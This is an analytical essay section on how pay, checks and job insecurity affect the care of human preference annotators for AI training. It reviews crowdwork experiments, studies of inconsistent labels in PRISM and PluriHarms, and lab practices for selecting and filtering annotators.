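Some of the risk may come from the lab. If the lab rejects 15% of careful batches and the company pays annotators only for batches the lab accepts, annotators need at least 18% more per accepted batch to make up for the rejections, and risk-averse annotators need more than that.

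Unpaid work was common on older platforms. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites a 2015 survey in which 94% of crowd workers said they had done work that was rejected or unpaid. The figure doesn't separate unfair rejections from deserved ones, but it suggests that experienced workers would discount a promised bonus.

### Cut times, cancelled projects and lawsuits

Recent reports describe several practices that would weaken the incentives in these models. Most of the evidence comes from workers, many of them anonymous, and from lawsuits that no court has decided.

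A time limit with no pay for overruns, which one contractor described to Bianet, conflicts most directly with careful work. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour and careful reading takes four minutes. With a four-minute allowance, careful reading earns $2. If the client cuts the allowance to two minutes and withholds pay for longer tasks, careful reading earns nothing, even if the guidelines require it, while a two-minute skim earns $1. Cutting allowances when annotators finish early also teaches them to work slowly.

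The same contractor said her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She said her team leaders seemed not to know whether the project would continue from day to day. She spent much of her time refreshing the screen without pay. In a survey of data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they received pay when no tasks were available. Unpaid waiting makes the job less worth keeping, so the threat of losing it gives workers less reason to be careful.

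Projects can also end without warning. Katya, the former marketer in 凤凰网's feature, had worked on her first Mercor project for two days when the company paused it, and a few days later a manager told the group it was cancelled. She had been counting on the income for the first and last months' rent on a flat. In Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, a woman with a doctorate says she took a $55-an-hour job through Mercor and learned about two weeks later that the contract was ending. Another worker told Bianet that he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that their project for Yandex, the Russian search company, was over after two years. He had otherwise found the work stable and well led.

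Some cancellations start with the client. Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement there. One worker said that Sama blamed a Swedish newspaper's exposé of how Meta's smart glasses collect private recordings, and that Meta had emptied the task queues on the night the exposé appeared. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* reports that Meta also paused its work with Mercor after hackers broke into Mercor's systems. On these accounts, neither decision was a response to careless labels, so in the model both decisions lower ρ without rewarding care.

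The allegations about pay are more serious and harder to assess. Futurism reports that contractors accused Mercor in November 2025 of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower hourly rate. It also counts three class actions over seven months that challenge Mercor's use of independent contractors. The Mercor statement it quotes addresses only the hack.

According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, misclassified workers as contractors and not paid them for time spent in queues. The settlement is not a court finding that the claims were true. Surge AI faces class actions alleging wage theft and misclassification.

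None of these reports measures the quality of the labels the companies delivered, though in Katya's account other workers also reviewed each finished task before the data moved on. The reviewers' effort is hidden too, so how thorough they were would depend on how the company paid them.

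## What experiments and annotation data say about the predictions

The contract models predict that annotators take more care when their pay depends on it, and no care when pay is flat and nobody checks. Most experiments that tested these predictions used Mechanical Turk workers and tasks with a known right answer, such as finding spelling errors, so that the experimenters could measure quality directly.

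### More pay, more work

Mason and Watts (2009) paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. According to The Penn Gazette, which reported on a talk by Watts, the study had three pay grades and a bonus for accuracy. Better-paid workers sorted more images, but the bonus had no measurable effect on accuracy. People who were doing badly handed in more bad work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so Mason and Watts suspect that higher pay raised workers' idea of a fair wage without motivating them more.

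Part of this result follows from the model. Raising the price per finished item without tying it to quality encourages annotators to do more items, not to read each one more closely. The failure of the accuracy bonus is harder to explain. The form of pay did matter, since a quota, which pays only when a set amount of work is completed, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

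### When a bonus improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. They asked a thousand workers to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article of 500 to 700 words, for a base payment of $0.50 each. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra $1 regardless of performance, and some got an extra $1 if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. About half of each group were also told that finding one error was enough to get their work accepted, which removed the usual risk of rejection.

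| Average errors found, compared with no bonus and no guarantee | No guarantee | Acceptance guaranteed for one error |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | no significant difference from +1.3 |

The conditional and unconditional bonuses each led workers to find 1.3 more errors out of 20, which is not a large improvement. The conditional bonus cost less because only 47% of workers earned it. Each extra error found cost the buyer about 36 cents under the conditional bonus and 77 cents under the unconditional one.

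The guaranteed group with no bonus comes closest to flat pay without checks. These workers could have stopped after one error and lost nothing. They found fewer errors, but the reported figures imply an average of at least four. If workers between them found all 20 errors, the 47% who earned the bonus found at least 15 each, so their group averaged at least seven, and the guaranteed group averaged 2.8 fewer. So flat pay reduces care without eliminating it, and a buyer who expects η = 0 is too pessimistic about at least some people.

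Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because workers feared rejection and now had more to lose, which is the logic of the no-shirking wage. But this seems to be only part of the explanation, because in their data, workers offered the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more errors even when acceptance was guaranteed. That difference wasn't among the six comparisons they tested, so it may be noise. In *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, Hassairi (2016) also reports signs from a field experiment in a US freelance market that higher wages cause more effort.

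Ho and colleagues explain their results with one change to the standard model. The worker still maximises expected pay minus effort, but the chances of earning the base pay and the bonus are now the worker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A buyer can therefore change effort without changing the contract, by changing what workers believe about the standard their work must meet.

### Where workers settle

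The model with continuous effort predicts that annotators aim just above the pass mark, so raising the mark should make them work more carefully until it is so high that they give up. Ho and colleagues varied the mark in a second proofreading experiment. Proofreaders found 1.1 more errors when offered a $1 bonus for finding 25% of the errors that others found, though this result was only marginally significant. They found 1.2 more when the mark was 75%. A mark of 100% had no significant effect.

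This result doesn't clearly contradict the prediction, because workers didn't know how many errors there were and so couldn't tell how many they had to find. A fourth group knew the threshold. They earned the dollar for finding five errors, which is the same standard as 25% of 20. They found 1.9 fewer errors than the 25% group and, by subtraction, about 0.8 fewer than people who were offered no bonus. The errors they found were spread just as far through the article, so they hadn't simply stopped reading early. A bonus with a low threshold that annotators know may therefore be worse than no bonus.

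The size of the bonus also matters. Adding a 5-cent bonus to the 50-cent base made little difference, but across all the amounts tested, an extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more errors found. If careful work takes a fixed amount of effort, as the earlier discussion of long guidelines suggested, a bonus too small to compensate for that effort would make little difference. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, and that the study had no group without a bonus. The 2013 study also found that changing the bonus between two consecutive tasks affected both quality and effort. The contract models don't predict this, because in them only the current offer matters.

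### Tasks on which effort does not help

Ho and colleagues tried three more tasks. In one, workers judged whether 20 pairs of images were identical, and a $1 bonus for getting 80% right produced better work than a flat payment of $1.50. In the other two, a bonus made no significant difference overall. Workers who transcribed handwriting already got 95% of words right without one, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed heavily accented speech got only 75% right, but apparently they couldn't make out more of the words however hard they listened.

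Time spent shows the same split. In the proofreading task, each extra minute went with 0.42 more errors found, and in the image task with 0.17 more correct answers. In the transcription tasks, time and quality had no significant relationship. Ho and colleagues suggest that a buyer run a small pilot at fixed pay and introduce a bonus only if slower workers do better. (Such a correlation may mislead, because slow workers may be better for other reasons.)

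Preference labels probably include both kinds of task. Finding the flawed step in one of two long proofs is like proofreading, while an annotator who doesn't know the mathematics is like someone listening to an accent they can't follow. The pilot is also harder to run on preference labels, since it needs a measure of quality. Golden questions can measure quality on clear pairs, but a quick look is enough for many of those, so the pilot could find no benefit from effort even if effort would improve the labels on difficult pairs.

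In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) also tested pay based on other workers' answers with real money, and found that workers did best when their pay depended on how well they anticipated their peers' answers. According to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreement each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. This is a large gain, given that Ho and colleagues put the performance bonuses in that experiment at only 3 cents on a base of 30. The experiment doesn't show whether annotators who label for weeks would drift towards a shared shortcut, which is the main worry about such schemes.

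### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these tasks have a right answer that a worker can miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no stable preference to report, in which case more effort wouldn't produce one. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a classic study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They sort annotations into four types:

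| Type | What produces the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read | Fix the task or screen annotators |
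| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real attitude, perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

In three of the diagnostics, an annotator gets the same question twice, and only the time, the wording or the order of the answers changes. A fourth compares an annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value. None of the four can detect that annotators disagree about what "helpful" means if each applies their own meaning consistently.

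Ghafouri and colleagues applied the time and wording tests to two public datasets. In PRISM people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is, both on 100-point scales rather than by choosing between two answers. If a gap of 15 points or more counts as inconsistent, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their near-duplicate items in PRISM and on 37% of their similar prompts in PluriHarms. The overall rate in PRISM is unclear, because the main text gives 20% and an appendix gives 55% for the same similarity threshold.

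They then looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same response from the same model twice, at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to annotations in general, since the sample included only inconsistent ones. The classification also relied heavily on content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about them, but someone who moves the slider without thinking would produce the same ratings.

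PluriHarms compared annotators' ratings within three pairs of prompts that it treats as equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

### Does systematic inconsistency refute the coin flip?

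Ghafouri and colleagues divided PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency score and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts.

This conflicts with the coin-flip model, in which carelessness shrinks a majority but can't reverse it in a large sample. Under that model, carelessness also shouldn't push ratings in a particular direction or depend on the wording.

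A defender of the model can answer much of this. Someone who moves a slider at random averages about 50. Nine of the 14 prompts in the wording analysis had average ratings above 50, so careless raters would look lenient on most of the prompts without being biased towards leniency. The inconsistency score also measures something other than carelessness. It divides the spread of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who gives a mild prompt 40 and a severe one 100 can therefore score as less consistent than one who gives both 100.

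The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators, and small panels often get the majority wrong by chance. If 70% of careful people would call a prompt harmful, five careful annotators reach the opposite verdict 16% of the time. At η = 0.6, this rises to 28%, even without bias. In the appendix, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some of the changes may therefore come from altering the panel, regardless of which annotators were kept.

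The model can also accommodate non-attitudes, where an annotator has no preference between two answers and the label is random whatever the value of η. Such items do little harm in training, but they make it harder to check annotators' work and set their pay. Suppose a careful annotator has firm preferences on 80% of items and none on the rest. This person gives the same label on 90% of hidden repeats, as does someone who has firm preferences on every item but reads about 89% of them. The careful annotator can't raise this score by reading more closely, but could raise it by always choosing the longer answer.

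The wording effects are harder to explain away. For a pair of prompts about security research, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the two averages were only a point apart, as one would expect if the errors were random. For the reactor prompts, the proportion was similar, at 24%, but the averages differed by 15 points. Either the wording changed people's ratings, or the prompts are less equivalent than Ghafouri and colleagues judged. They add that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but concede that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences.

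An experiment could test whether annotators are inconsistent because they make little effort or because they lack preferences. It would pay randomly chosen annotators more for careful work and measure whether they become more consistent. The extra pay could not depend on consistency itself, because annotators could then earn it by following a fixed rule. Neither dataset allows this comparison, so it is unknown how much of the inconsistency could be removed by paying for careful work.

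### Selecting annotators who agree

Labs have also used agreement to decide whom to hire. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. OpenAI's researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments and graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts.

Such a cutoff selects for care when the test pairs are clear, but also for conformity when they are contested. Suppose the researcher always chooses the answer that 95% of careful people prefer. A fully careful candidate then agrees with the researcher 95% of the time, and the cutoff removes people who read less than about 56% of the items. On the contested 80–20 pairs from the earlier example, a fully careful and sincere candidate agrees with the supervisor only 74% of the time and just misses the cutoff, while someone who guesses what the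 supervisor would choose agrees 90% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers wanted annotators to conform, at least in part, to the researchers' own preferences. They wrote that they were aligning the model to those preferences, and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In a 2022 project, Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. These are early examples and may not reflect what labs do now.

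Neither approach isolates effort. Candidates who know that a test decides who gets hired have a reason to read carefully during it, and may stop once they have the job. Unclear instructions, like low effort, lower agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without knowing whose standard to apply, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

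### Labels from users who are not paid

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The company has no contract to design for these users, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that it also can't use the usual checks, because it doesn't choose the questions and can't ask users to label them again.

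Many users will read at least one of the answers because they wanted an answer to their question, even though no pay and no checks should produce η = 0. They also know better than a hired annotator what they were asking for.

Cai and Li use the same coin-flip formula as the contract papers, but treat η as a fixed trait of each user. To estimate it, they propose generating the two answers with different models, A and B. If careful users prefer A's answer in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η picks A with probability

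½ + η(μ − ½)

With μ = 0.7, an attentive user picks A 70% of the time, while one who chooses at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates the distribution of η across users, and the company trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models.

The method needs many labels from each user. At μ = 0.7, telling an attentive user from a coin-flipper with about 2% error takes roughly 100 comparisons, and at μ = 0.6 roughly 400. The company also has to know μ, because someone who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen labels by engineers or language experts. With 40 labels, the estimate's standard error would be about seven percentage points.

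Like agreement with a supervisor, the method also confuses care with conformity. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes A and B equally would appear to be answering at random, so the company would discard that user's labels and keep those of people who favour A. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the users' questions into account to reduce this problem.

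### Which predictions have tests on preference labels

In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues report an experiment on Prolific with paid annotators and preference pairs. It mainly concerns whether such questions reveal careless work. Most of the evidence for how annotators respond to different contracts comes from other tasks or from simulated annotators:

| Prediction | Evidence | On preference labels? |
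|---|---|---|
| Golden questions reveal care | Liu and colleagues' experiment on Prolific | Yes |
| A bonus for quality raises care | Proofreading and image comparison, but not transcription | No |
| Flat pay without checks removes all care | Proofreading, where care fell but didn't disappear | No |
| Annotators settle just above a pass mark | Proofreading, only when workers could see the mark | No |
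| Proportional pay reduces the buyer's loss faster than a bonus as checks increase | Simulations by Liu and colleagues | Real preference data, simulated effort |
| Pay based on peers' answers raises care | Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment | No |
| Scores based on peers' labels expose people who copy an AI | Zhang and colleagues' tests | Real labels, simulated cheats |
| Planted AI mistakes keep annotators alert at a stable cost | Simulations by Yin and colleagues | No |

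Measured rates of hidden AI use also come from other online tasks. The predictions about data companies, including that a fixed price leads a company to stop checking, are based on theory and worked examples.
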